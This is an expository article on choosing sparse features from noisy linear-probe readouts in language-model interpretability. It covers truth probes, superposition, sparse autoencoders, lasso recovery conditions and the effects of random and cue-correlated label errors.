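# Selecting Sparse Features from Noisy Probe Readouts in Interpretability Research

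## What does it mean for a probe to rely on a feature?

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained neural networks work by examining their internals. One standard tool is the probe, a small, usually linear model that predicts some property of the input from the numbers a larger network computes while processing that input. Researchers can't tell from good predictions alone what the probe relies on inside the network, so they try to find out by selecting a short list of internal variables from thousands or millions of candidates. Statisticians call this task variable selection and have long known that errors in the data can spoil it.

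### A probe for truth

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation and written *h* below. The concept is the property a researcher wants to track, and the running example is whether a statement is true. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) fed the LLaMA-2 language models simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and recorded the activation at the final punctuation mark. Each statement has a label that records the concept, 1 for true and 0 for false, though labels can be wrong.

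A linear probe turns an activation into a single number, the readout:

*r* = *w*·*h* + *b*

Here *w* is a vector of weights, *b* is a constant, and a positive *r* counts as "true". Logistic regression adjusts *w* until the readouts predict the labels well. Marks and Tegmark also used a simpler method, in which *w* is the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones.

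Such probes can be very accurate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one by Bürger and colleagues that classifies unambiguous statements with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, rebuilt the same kind of probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Their probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher readout than a randomly chosen false one 98% of the time. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose one reason a network might develop a truth direction. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a network that separates true from false predicts the next words better. They demonstrated this in a one-layer toy network and found a matching pattern in pretrained models.

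### Features, superposition and latents

A feature is any internal variable that could go on the short list. The simplest candidate is a neuron, a single coordinate of an activation in a layer where the architecture gives single coordinates a special role. In language models this rarely works well, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, propose treating features as directions in activation space instead. If feature *i* has direction *d*ᵢ and is present in amount *x*ᵢ, the activation is the sum

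*h* = *x*₁*d*₁ + *x*₂*d*₂ + …

They admit that "feature" is hard to define. Their preferred working definition, which they concede is slightly circular, is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably have a dedicated neuron for.

The sum can have more terms than the activation has coordinates. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. In one of their toy networks, five features had to share two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. The price is interference. If the directions have length one, projecting the activation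 onto *d*₁ gives

*d*₁·*h* = *x*₁ + *x*₂(*d*₁·*d*₂) + *x*₃(*d*₁·*d*₃) + …

so every other active feature leaks a little into the measurement of the first one. These results come from small networks on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far they carry over to real ones.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo superposition. They rest on the hypothesis, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, that dense activations are sparse combinations of many more meaningful directions. An SAE is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

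*h* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *e*

The learned set is the dictionary. Each entry is a latent, with a direction *d*ᵢ and an activation *f*ᵢ that is zero on most inputs, and *e* is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. Tiwari and colleagues used an SAE with 16,384 latents. Putting the sum into the formula for the probe gives, with constants absorbed into *b*,

*r* = *b* + *f*₁(*w*·*d*₁) + *f*₂(*w*·*d*₂) + … + *w*·*e*

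The truth readout is now a weighted sum of latents plus a remainder. We can't quite determine what the probe relies on just by reading off the largest terms, because "relies on" is ambiguous.

### Information, readout, behaviour

The claim that the truth probe relies on a feature may mean that the feature carries *information* about truth, so that its average value differs between true and false statements. It may mean that editing that feature alone changes the probe's *readout*, which for a linear probe means that the feature has a non-zero coefficient. Or it may mean that editing the feature changes the network's *behaviour*, so that the model answers "False" where it used to answer "True". The behavioural claim is close to the philosopher Harding's use criterion. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), this criterion requires the system to use the information to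 perform its task.

A small invented example shows how the three differ. It adds a third variable to the two-variable example in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025). Let *T* be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Let *F* be how familiar the names in the statement are, with mean zero, variance one and no relation to truth. Let *E* be unrelated random noise, also with variance one. Suppose the network computes three features from these variables, and its own answers depend only on *x*₁, a sort of "sounds right" signal.

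| Feature | Correlation with truth | Coefficient in the best linear probe | Does editing it change the network's answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ = *T* + *F* | 0.71 | 1 | Yes |
| *x*₂ = *F* | 0 | −1 | No |
| *x*₃ = *T* + *E* | 0.71 | 0 | No |

The best probe is *x*₁ − *x*₂, because the subtraction removes familiarity and leaves exactly *T*. So *x*₂ has a large coefficient even though it carries no information about truth on its own. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. *x*₃ is as informative as *x*₁ but has a coefficient of zero. A general habit of answering "True", whether or not the statement is true, would be a feature that affects behaviour but is absent from the probe.

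Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) show in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that many popular feature-importance methods assign importance to suppressors, and they argue that users routinely mistake this for evidence of association with the target. For the same reason, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) keeps separate lists of features related to the target and features that influence the model. Both papers base their arguments on general statistical models rather than network activations.

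A linear probe whose readout correlates with truth must have at least one feature that is both informative and weighted, because the covariance of the readout with truth is the sum, over features, of each coefficient times that feature's covariance with truth. Here, that feature is *x*₁. The readout claim must also specify that the other features are held fixed. Switching to a statement with more familiar names raises *x*₁ and *x*₂ together, so the readout doesn't change. It changes only if someone edits *x*₂ by itself inside the network.

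The information claim holds only relative to a dataset. Marks and Tegmark measured how strongly the truth of a statement correlates with the probability the largest LLaMA-2 model assigns to its text. The correlation was 0.85 for plain statements about cities, but −0.63 for the same statements with "not" inserted, because the model assigns "Paris is not in France" a higher probability than most of its true alternatives. A feature that tracks probable text is therefore evidence of truth in the first dataset and of falsehood in the second. Information about a concept is also easy to find. An activation can't carry more of it than the input text does, so Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, which is how well simple properties of the input already predict the concept.

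On real activations, it is easy to find cases where a probe's readout changes much more than the model's behaviour. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the 16 latents best aligned with their truth probe, the readout shifted considerably, but the model changed its answer on only about 6% of statements.

### Looking for a small support

Take *n* statements and *p* candidate features, and let *t* be the quantity to explain. The usual model is linear:

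*t* = *β*₁*x*₁ + … + *β*ₚ*x*ₚ + noise

The support is the set of features whose true coefficient is not zero. The selection problem is to find the support from the data, assuming it contains only *k* features, where *k* is far smaller than *p*. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a review of that field, draws a parallel between this problem and interpretability, since both involve searching for a few interpretable variables among many candidates. Checking every possible set is infeasible because 16,384 latents allow about 10⁵⁴ different sets of 16.

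Researchers expect a small support mainly because they hope that each latent in the dictionary stands for one human-sized concept, in which case one concept should need few latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) states this as a hypothesis and builds its probes on it, using only the *k* latents whose average activations differ most between the two classes. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) instead gets a sparse truth direction from a logistic regression on SAE latents, with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. A small support is also practical, because a person can inspect 16 latents but not 16,384.

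The theory of superposition gives this hope only limited support, because it says that each feature is rarely *active*, not that few features *matter* for a given concept. A network could easily spread truth over hundreds of latents, each inactive most of the time. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes with more latents did better across 113 classification datasets, which is some evidence that a short list of latents misses part of a concept. And for a fixed probe the exact support is almost certainly enormous, because a learned direction *d*ᵢ will hardly ever be exactly orthogonal to *w*. "Small" therefore has to mean that a few latents reproduce most of the variation in the readout. Tiwari and colleagues fitted a penalised mask of this sort to their truth probe, and 30 latents had a mask weight above one half, though that number depends on the penalty and cut-off.

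### Where error enters

Suppose a measurement records *z* = *x* + *u*, where *x* is the true value and *u* is the error. Statisticians call the error classical if it is independent of the true value and of everything else in the model, like the random jitter of a thermometer. The reliability of *z* is then the share of its variance that comes from *x*, Var(*x*) / (Var(*x*) + Var(*u*)). The error is differential if it depends on other features or on the outcome, as when a thermometer reads high for patients a nurse already believes to be ill. Most corrections assume classical error, but errors in probing data are rarely purely classical.

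Labels are the familiar source of noise. Marks and Tegmark wrote their own simple statements partly because the datasets they reused from earlier work contain ambiguous, malformed and controversial ones. Kantamneni and colleagues simulated the problem on real activations by flipping up to half of the training labels at random. Even random flips aren't strictly classical error, since they can only lower a label of 1 or raise a label of 0, but they are independent of every feature given the true label, and they mostly weaken the signal. Annotators who mark familiar-sounding statements as true are a worse problem, because their errors correlate with *F* and can put the wrong feature into the support.

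The readout adds its own error when researchers use it as a stand-in for the concept. Marks and Tegmark say their data cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable", so a probe trained on that data may track any of the three. Accuracy also does not distinguish between probes with very different top features. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic-regression truth probes with different strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large weights). All of them reached at least 98% accuracy on the training data, but the most strongly regularised probe shared almost none of its 30 top features with the unregularised one.

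Measurement error is less obvious in feature values because software records activations exactly. The error arises when feature values are estimated from those activations. Suppose two unit-length directions have a dot product of 0.1, and the second feature is present at strength 5 while the first is absent. Projection onto the first direction then gives 0.5 instead of 0. This error depends on another feature, so it is differential by construction. An SAE filters out some of this leakage but adds reconstruction error of its own. In the study by Tiwari and colleagues, the reconstructed activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the originals. Noise of this kind tends to shrink the coefficient of the badly measured feature and shift its weight to correlated features.

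Last, the dictionary may be wrong. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a network with one feature for cats and one for cars. A dictionary might instead contain "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", which span the same space but don't correspond to meaningful concepts. The formula *z* = *x* + *u* assumes that there is a true variable *x* to measure, but here there may be none. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that nobody has a ground truth for the concepts a language model uses, so we can't directly check how bad a given dictionary is.

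### Two regressions, two questions

The phrase "noisy readout" can be confusing, because a linear readout is a noisy measure of the concept but an exact function of the activation. Running the same statement through the same network twice, with the same numerical settings, gives the same readout. With enough varied statements, regressing the readouts on the activations gives a perfect fit and recovers *w*. Regressing them on SAE latents misses only *w*·*e*, the part of the readout that the SAE lost.

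The selected features describe the probe if the target *t* in the selection problem is the readout, but if *t* is the label, they describe the concept, or at least the concept as the annotators recorded it. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* makes the same distinction in neuroimaging, between the covariance of brain connectivity with the age a model predicts and its correlation with a person's actual age.

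The three-feature case shows how far the answers can differ. Suppose somebody trained the truth probe only on statements with equally familiar names. Because familiarity never varied, subtracting it would not have improved accuracy, and the probe learned to output *x*₁ alone. On ordinary statements, its readout is *T* + *F*, which gets about 16% of them wrong if *F* follows a normal distribution. A regression of this readout on the three features correctly selects *x*₁, while a regression of the true labels on the same features correctly selects *x*₁ and *x*₂, and both fit perfectly.

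It is a mistake to run the regression on the readout and report the result as a finding about truth, though this is tempting when labels are hard to get and readouts are easy to get. The readout's error about truth is *r* − *T* = *F*, which is exactly *x*₂, one of the candidate features. The error is therefore differential, and more data will not help, because even with a million statements the regression on the readout still selects *x*₁ alone.

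## How are sparse features selected when the data are clean?

Picking out the few features that matter is hard even when every label is correct and every feature value is exact, because correlated features can substitute for one another. The theorems in this section come from general statistics and mostly concern linear regression, so they apply to a language model only if its features meet the theorems' conditions. But the experiments use real activations.

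### The *k*-sparse probe

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, introduced sparse probing as a way to locate concepts in language models. A *k*-sparse probe is a linear probe that uses at most *k* features. If *x*ᵢ is the list of *p* feature values for example *i* and *y*ᵢ is its label, training the probe means solving

minimise loss(*y*₁, *w*·*x*₁ + *b*) + … + loss(*y*ₙ, *w*·*x*ₙ + *b*), with at most *k* of the weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₚ non-zero

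The loss measures how badly each readout predicts its label. Without the limit on *k*, the usual losses are easy to minimize because they are convex. They are shaped like a single bowl, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill reaches the bottom. With the limit, fitting the weights is still easy for any given set of features, but there is no downhill path from one set to a better one.

The largest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied has 16,384 neurons in each layer, so trying every set of three neurons from one layer would take over 700 billion fits. Extending the best single feature may not produce the best pair, because the best pair may not contain that feature. The general problem is NP-hard, so researchers use shortcuts in practice. NP-hard means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

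### Scoring features one at a time

The shortcut that needs the least compute is to score each feature by the absolute difference between its average over the positive examples and its average over the negative examples, then keep the *k* features with the highest scores. The probe is a logistic regression on those *k* features. This score depends on the feature's units, so a feature with a very wide spread can rank highly even though its values overlap heavily between the two classes. The F-statistic corrects for this by dividing the variance between the classes by the variance within them.

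Mutual information measures how much knowing a feature's value reduces uncertainty about the label. It is zero only if the two are independent, so it can detect a feature that the difference in means misses, such as one that is near zero for false statements and either strongly positive or strongly negative for true ones. But a linear probe can't make much use of that feature, so a high score doesn't guarantee a useful weight.

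Both scores miss features that help only in combination. In the invented truth example, the suppressor *x*₂ (familiarity) scores zero on both, so with *k* = 2 either ranking selects *x*₁ (truth plus familiarity) and *x*₃ (truth plus noise). If familiarity and the noise follow normal distributions, the resulting probe misclassifies about 8% of statements, while a probe on *x*₁ and *x*₂ makes no errors. Scoring features separately also wastes selections on duplicates, because if a dictionary contains five near-copies of *x*₁, all five rank at the top.

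### Selecting features jointly

The lasso considers all the features at once. For a numerical target *t*, it chooses coefficients that minimise

½ × (mean squared error) + *λ*(|*β*₁| + … + |*β*ₚ|)

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. For true-or-false labels, researchers replace the squared error with the logistic loss and call the method L1-penalised logistic regression. To see why many coefficients come out as exactly zero, consider the residual, the part of the target that the fitted model leaves unexplained. A feature's coefficient stays at zero as long as its covariance with the residual is smaller than *λ* in absolute value. A larger *λ* usually gives a shorter list. The problem is convex, so it remains manageable with thousands of features.

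Because the residual changes as features enter, the lasso can find suppressors. Once *x*₁ is in the model of truth, the residual contains unwanted familiarity, which *x*₂ can correct. The lasso is less reliable with groups of similar features. Hussami and Tibshirani (2013), in *A Component Lasso*, note that it tends to include only one of a group of highly correlated relevant variables. A feature's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it is irrelevant. The elastic net, which adds a penalty on squared coefficients, tends to spread the weight over the whole group. Hussami and Tibshirani also point out that when there are more features than examples, there is always a lasso solution with no more non-zero coefficients than examples.

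Stepwise methods select features gradually. Forward selection starts with none and repeatedly adds the feature that most improves the fit. In the truth example, *x*₁ and *x*₃ are equally good first choices, so chance decides between them. If the method starts with *x*₁, it adds *x*₂ next and the probe is perfect. If it starts with *x*₃, it adds *x*₁ and then *x*₂, so the final set includes *x*₃ unnecessarily. Backward selection starts with many features and removes the weak ones. Gurnee and colleagues use a version called adaptive thresholding, which repeatedly trains a regularised probe, keeps the features with the largest weights and retrains on those. It handles suppressors well if they are present at the start, but near-copies of a feature can split its weight until each looks too weak to keep.

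Exact search is sometimes possible for small *k*. Gurnee and colleagues used a cutting-plane algorithm, which keeps a lower bound on the loss for each set of *k* features. It repeatedly fits the set with the lowest bound and uses the result to tighten the bounds. It stops when no remaining set could beat the best one found, which proves that the answer is optimal without fitting every set.

They compared these methods on neurons from seven language models. The table gives the average F1 score on held-out data, using the best layer for each model and concept. F1 combines precision (the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of positive examples it finds).

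| Selection method | F1 with 1 neuron | F1 with 8 neurons | Runtime in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference in means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1-penalised logistic regression | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Exact search | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

Every method was limited to the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference in means, and the exact search was limited to the top 50. This filter would have removed a suppressor with no difference in means before any of the more sophisticated methods started. The table therefore provides little evidence about features that help only in combination, and the similar scores are weak evidence that the choice of method hardly matters. The exact search also had a one-minute limit, which it often reached for larger *k*. This helps explain how a heuristic could score higher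 than a method designed to be optimal. Similar scores also don't mean that the methods selected the same neurons.

### What exact recovery requires

Statisticians can prove that the lasso recovers the support, but only under certain conditions. Suppose the linear model is correct, each feature has variance one, and the noise in the target has standard deviation *σ*.

The first two requirements are enough examples and large enough coefficients. According to *Model Selection for High-Dimensional Regression under the Generalized Irrepresentability Condition* (2013), these apply to any method. There must be at least as many examples as features in the support, and every true coefficient must be at least of order *σ*/√*n*, even when all the features are perfectly uncorrelated. With many candidates, the bar rises slightly. *False Discovery Rate Control via Debiased Lasso* (2018) describes results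 for random Gaussian data in which the lasso recovers the support if the smallest true coefficient exceeds a constant times

*σ*√(log *p* / *n*)

The formula includes a logarithm because, among *p* irrelevant features, the largest chance correlation with the noise grows at about this rate. By this formula, going from 16,384 candidate features to a million raises the number of examples needed by only about 40%, whereas halving the smallest coefficient quadruples it.

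The remaining requirement concerns correlations between features, and more data can't fix it. Zhao and Yu named it the irrepresentable condition in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*. Let *S* be the support, *C*ₛₛ the covariance matrix of the features in it, and *C*ⱼₛ the covariances between an outside feature *j* and those in the support. The condition is that for every outside feature

|*C*ⱼₛ *C*ₛₛ⁻¹ sign(*β*ₛ)| < 1

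where sign(*β*ₛ) lists +1 for each positive true coefficient and −1 for each negative one. In other words, regress the outside feature on the true features, flip the sign of any regression coefficient that belongs to a feature with a negative effect, and add them up. The total must lie strictly between −1 and 1.

In one example, two uncorrelated true features have equal positive effects, so that *t* = *x*₁ + *x*₂. A third feature, *x*₃, has no effect on *t* but has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the other two. Regressing *x*₃ on *x*₁ and *x*₂ gives coefficients of 0.6 each, which sum to 1.2. The condition fails, so we can't rely on the lasso to exclude *x*₃.

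The lasso selects the wrong set at every positive *λ* because the penalty shrinks the coefficients. If the lasso left *x*₃ out, the penalty would reduce the other two coefficients from 1 to 1 − *λ*, leaving a residual of *λx*₁ + *λx*₂. The covariance of *x*₃ with this residual is 0.6*λ* + 0.6*λ* = 1.2*λ*, which is more than *λ*, so *x*₃ has to enter the model. With no noise and unlimited data, *x*₃ gets a coefficient of about 0.71*λ* and the true features get about 1 − 1.43*λ* each, as long as *λ* is below 0.7. Between 0.7 and 1.2, the lasso selects only *x*₃, because it has a higher covariance with the target than either true feature does.

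The condition depends on the signs of the coefficients as well as the correlations. If the target were *x*₁ − *x*₂ instead, the total would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and the condition would hold easily. The earlier truth example fails by a wider margin than this one. Its total for the redundant feature *x*₃ is 2, or 1.7 if we first rescale the features to equal variance. With the original scaling and *λ* = 0.1, the lasso gives the three features coefficients of 0.7, −0.6 and 0.1. Raising *λ* to 0.25 removes the suppressor and keeps the redundant feature.

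According to *Constraints and Conditions* (2016), the irrepresentable condition rules out false selections in the noiseless case, and a minimum coefficient size then ensures that no true feature is missed. *On the sign recovery by LASSO, thresholded LASSO and thresholded Basis Pursuit* (2018) cites a theorem by Wainwright that the condition is necessary for the lasso to recover the signs of the coefficients with high probability. Other methods can succeed without it. In the case with correlations of 0.6, an exact search over pairs finds *x*₁ and *x*₂ because no other pair reproduces the target.

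*Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) shows that when the condition fails, the lasso can still keep the true features and add only a limited number of false ones, under weaker assumptions. *Near-ideal model selection by ℓ1 minimization* (2008) shows that the condition holds with high probability for "generic" sparse signals, but also gives special examples in which the lasso does badly. The features behind a concept like truth probably don't count as generic, and a learned dictionary may well contain families of closely related latents. Researchers also can't check the condition directly, because its formula requires the support, which is what they are trying to find. Measurement error makes things worse by changing the correlations on which the condition depends.

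### Good predictions from the wrong features

The lasso can predict well even when it selects a false feature. In the case with correlations of 0.6, setting *λ* = 0.1 gives a model that explains about 99% of the variance in the target, although one of its three features is false. The false feature alone, with its best coefficient, explains 72%.

van de Geer and Bühlmann (2009), in *On the conditions used to prove oracle results for the Lasso*, map out which conditions imply which results. For prediction, a weaker requirement called the compatibility condition is enough. It concerns combinations of features in which the true features hold at least half of the total absolute weight, and it says that no such combination may cancel out to zero. A constant *φ*² measures how far they stay from cancelling. If the support has *k* features and the data contain no noise, the lasso's mean squared prediction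 error is at most

*λ*²*k* / *φ*²

with *λ* here multiplying the penalty in a version of the lasso without the factor of ½. In the case with correlations of 0.6, *φ*² is 0.28, so the guarantee for prediction holds while the one for selection fails. This makes sense, since prediction only requires the weighted sum to come out right. If *x*₃ can supply part of what *x*₁ and *x*₂ would have contributed, the predictions hardly suffer.

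Tuning the penalty for predictive accuracy can add to the problem. Hussami and Tibshirani simulated data with eight variables in two unrelated groups of four. Each group had two relevant and two irrelevant variables, all correlated with each other at 0.8. The irrepresentable condition held narrowly, with a total of 0.89 for every irrelevant variable. They used 20 training examples and chose *λ* by its prediction error on another 20. In the median run, the lasso selected all the relevant variables, but about 40% of the variables it selected were irrelevant. The small, noisy samples must have contributed to this. But the *λ* that predicts best is also often too small for selection, because strong penalties shrink the useful coefficients along with the useless ones.

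High accuracy shows that the selected features carry enough information to predict the label in this dataset. Other sets of features may carry just as much, so high accuracy is no evidence that the probe uses the right ones.

### Sparse probing in language models

Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know how few neurons a probe needs to read a concept. They trained probes for more than 100 concepts, from parts of speech to a named person's occupation, on seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They selected neurons from the MLP layers, which process each token separately. These layers also apply a nonlinear function to each neuron individually, which can make training more likely to align concepts with single neurons.

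Some concepts seemed to have their own neuron. One neuron was active almost only on French text, and setting it to zero in the smallest model raised the prediction loss on French by 8% on average while barely affecting other text. In the largest model, setting a French neuron to zero raised the loss by only 0.2%, so a neuron can be an excellent detector of a concept without the model depending much on it. Larger models needed fewer neurons per concept on average, but the trend varied a lot. The number needed for parts of speech hardly changed with size, and a broad concept could split into narrower ones with their own neurons.

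The team also probed for 21 compound words such as "social security", with phrases containing only one of the two words as negative examples. In early layers, many single neurons separated the classes almost perfectly, but on a wider sample of text they also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The sum of three such neurons was far more specific than any one of them and separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed. This is strong evidence of superposition in a real language model.

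A probe that needs several neurons doesn't always indicate superposition. The concept "living female soccer player" might be the combination of three neurons, one for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer. "Athlete" might be the union of separate neurons for each sport. Like superposition, both cases give poor accuracy with one neuron and good accuracy with several. Gurnee and colleagues suggest checking which neurons are active together, since only one sport's neuron should respond to a typical athlete, but this doesn't settle cases like the soccer player, where the concept is a combination.

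They tried to find a neuron for falsehood and failed. On a dataset of true and false factual completions, probes with few neurons did poorly, and accuracy kept improving until about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% in the best layer. They suspect that even this probe detected something like confusion at an unexpected completion rather than falsehood. It therefore seems doubtful that a small support is enough for truth, at least in these models and with neurons as the candidates.

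Even with clean labels, results can depend on the choice of examples. If a dataset for "politician" contains only people's names, the probe can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for politics in general. One neuron achieved an F1 score above 0.95 at detecting scientific paper titles, yet titles made up less than half of its activations in the raw counts. Most of the rest were section headings, which were too rare among the random negative examples to affect the score. Sparse probes can also leave out important neurons that are redundant within the dataset. To find these, Gurnee and colleagues recommend removing the selected neurons and repeating the search.

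### High accuracy without representation

If single neurons respond to so many things, learned latents ought to be better candidates. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested this with transcoders. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing an activation. It does this with a large set of latents, only a few of which are active at once. For comparison, they treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate features.

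Neurons did better than transcoder latents on the 113 classification tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had assembled for SAEs. Across nine model-transcoder pairs, the best single neuron had an average AUC of 0.84 to 0.88, compared with 0.79 to 0.85 for the best single latent. AUC is the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher readout than a random negative one. Neurons also did better when probes used more features. Both sets of scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test data to choose the best layer for each task.

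The two sets of candidates overlap considerably. About two thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, between 58% and 83% of all latent activations came from latents whose directions closely matched a single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. At a width of about 260,000 latents, only about 20,400 had a close match in the other run, and 12,600 of those matched neurons. With a different training recipe, 67,000 latents recurred and only 13,000 matched neurons, so the figures depend heavily on how the transcoder is trained. With either recipe, a short list selected from one transcoder may contain latents that another lacks.

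Transcoders outperformed neurons on one kind of task, detecting specific word pairs, or bigrams. Shabalin and Piotrowski extended this test to 1,500 bigrams, again with negative examples that contained only one of the two words. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, the average AUC with a single feature was 0.85 to 0.89 for neurons and 0.96 to 0.99 for transcoder latents. With eight features, neurons reached 0.98 to 0.99 and the gap nearly vanished. Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked up the text that most strongly activated the best single feature for each bigram. This text contained the target bigram in 75.6% of cases for latents and 0.0% for neurons.

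They conclude that sparse probing can show high accuracy even when the selected feature doesn't represent the concept. One text per feature is a harsh test, and it can't detect a bigram that several neurons represent jointly, as in the "social security" example. But it does show that the selected neurons aren't dedicated bigram detectors, although their AUC alone might have suggested they were. A comparison on Qwen 3 4B supports the same warning using transcoders instead of neurons. Two transcoders had similar AUC on the bigram tasks, but their pass rates on the same check were 21.7% and 2.6%.

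## What do noisy labels do to the selection?

All the selection methods so far used correct labels. Real labels come from tired annotators, old databases and other language models, so some are wrong. How much this harms the selection depends partly on how many labels are wrong, but mostly on whether the mistakes are related to any of the candidate features.

### Random flips

Suppose half the statements in a dataset are true, and every label has the same probability *r* of being wrong. Take a feature that averages *μ*₁ on true statements and *μ*₀ on false ones. Among the statements labelled true, a share 1 − *r* really are true, so the feature's average over them is (1 − *r*)*μ*₁ + *rμ*₀. Among those labelled false it is (1 − *r*)*μ*₀ + *rμ*₁. The difference between the two averages is

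(1 − 2*r*)(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)

When 20% of labels are flipped, a feature's difference in means falls to 0.6 of its true value. It falls to 0.2 of its true value at 40% and to zero at 50%. Because the factor is the same for every feature, a ranking by difference in means stays the same on average.

In a finite dataset, the weaker signal must be detected against about the same amount of chance variation, so the number of examples needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2*r*)², which is about 2.8 at 20% flips and 25 at 40%. Suppose we want to find one latent, among 16,384 candidates, whose average differs between the classes by half a standard deviation. With that many candidates, about one irrelevant latent will differ by four standard errors by chance, so the relevant one must differ by roughly four as well. That takes about 260 examples with clean labels, 710 with 20% flips and 6,400 with 40%. These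 figures assume that the averages are roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful for latents active on only a handful of examples.

Label noise shrinks the difference in means more when the concept is rare. If only 5% of statements are true and 20% of labels flip, 83% of the statements labelled true are false, and the difference in means falls to 0.16 of its true value. But it still shrinks by the same factor for every feature, even if annotators miss true statements more often than they wrongly accept false ones, as long as their mistakes don't depend on anything else about the statement.

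Methods that consider the features jointly behave similarly. Random flips multiply every feature's covariance with the label by 1 − 2*r*, so all the least-squares coefficients, including those of suppressors, shrink by the same factor. The correlations between features don't change, so the flips don't affect whether the irrepresentable condition holds. But the lasso also needs the true coefficients to be large enough, and the weakest ones are now too small. Random flips therefore mainly cause selection to miss real features.

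A probe flexible enough to fit wrong labels is an exception. An unpenalised linear probe can fit almost any set of labels if activations have more coordinates than there are examples. It fits the wrong ones by giving weight to whatever happens to distinguish the mislabelled examples from the rest.

### Errors that follow a cue

Now suppose that annotators tend to mark a false statement as true when it mentions familiar names. In an invented dataset, half the statements are true and, independently, half mention familiar names. Two binary features record truth and familiarity without error. The table shows the coefficients in a linear regression of the labels on both features, with unlimited data.

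| How the labels arise | Share of labels that are wrong | Coefficient of truth | Coefficient of familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Random flips | 10% | 0.8 | 0 |
| Annotators accept 40% of the familiar false statements | 10% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Random flips | 25% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Annotators accept all of the familiar false statements | 25% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A given share of wrong labels lowers the coefficient of truth equally in both cases. But when the errors follow the cue, familiarity also gets a nonzero coefficient. In the last row, no method can distinguish the concept from the cue using the labels alone, because the labels depend on both in the same way.

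More data makes this problem worse. Suppose annotators accept 40% of the familiar false statements, the features are rescaled to variance one, and there are 16,384 irrelevant latents. Familiarity then has a covariance of 0.1 with the labels. With 100 examples, the lasso needs a penalty of about 0.12 to keep out all the irrelevant latents, and this keeps out familiarity too. With 1,000 examples, a penalty of about 0.04 is enough, so familiarity enters the model. Testing on held-out data labelled by the same annotators doesn't reveal the mistake, because a probe that uses familiarity predicts their labels better.

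Errors of this kind are probably more common when a language model assigns the labels, since a model is likely to mislabel similar text in similar ways. A majority vote among several models removes these errors only if the models make different ones.

### Which responses identify the right direction?

A true-or-false label isn't a linear function of the features even when it is correct. Genzel and Kutyniok (2016), in *A Mathematical Framework for Feature Selection from Real-World Data with Non-Linear Observations*, prove that standard methods such as the lasso can cope with this. Their result belongs to general statistics, and they didn't test it on network activations. They assume that the response *y* depends on the features only through one weighted sum,

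*y* = *f*(*z*₁*s*₁ + … + *z*ₚ*s*ₚ)

where *s*₁, …, *s*ₚ are the features and *z*₁, …, *z*ₚ are the weights to recover. The function *f* may be unknown, non-linear and even random, but its randomness must be independent of the features. The features themselves must follow a normal distribution.

Normality matters because it makes uncorrelated combinations of the features independent. Call the weighted sum *g*, scaled to variance one. Any combination of features that is uncorrelated with *g* is then also independent of *g*, and so of the response. A linear regression finds nothing to gain from it, and all the weight goes to *g*, multiplied by

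*μ* = the average of *f*(*g*) × *g*

The weights are therefore correct except for their overall scale. If each label is the sign of *g* (+1 or −1), flipped with probability *r*, then *μ* is about 0.8 × (1 − 2*r*), the same shrinkage as before. Genzel and Kutyniok extend the guarantee from squared error to other strictly convex losses, including the logistic loss, and note that recovery is possible even with a flip rate close to 50%, but not at exactly 50%.

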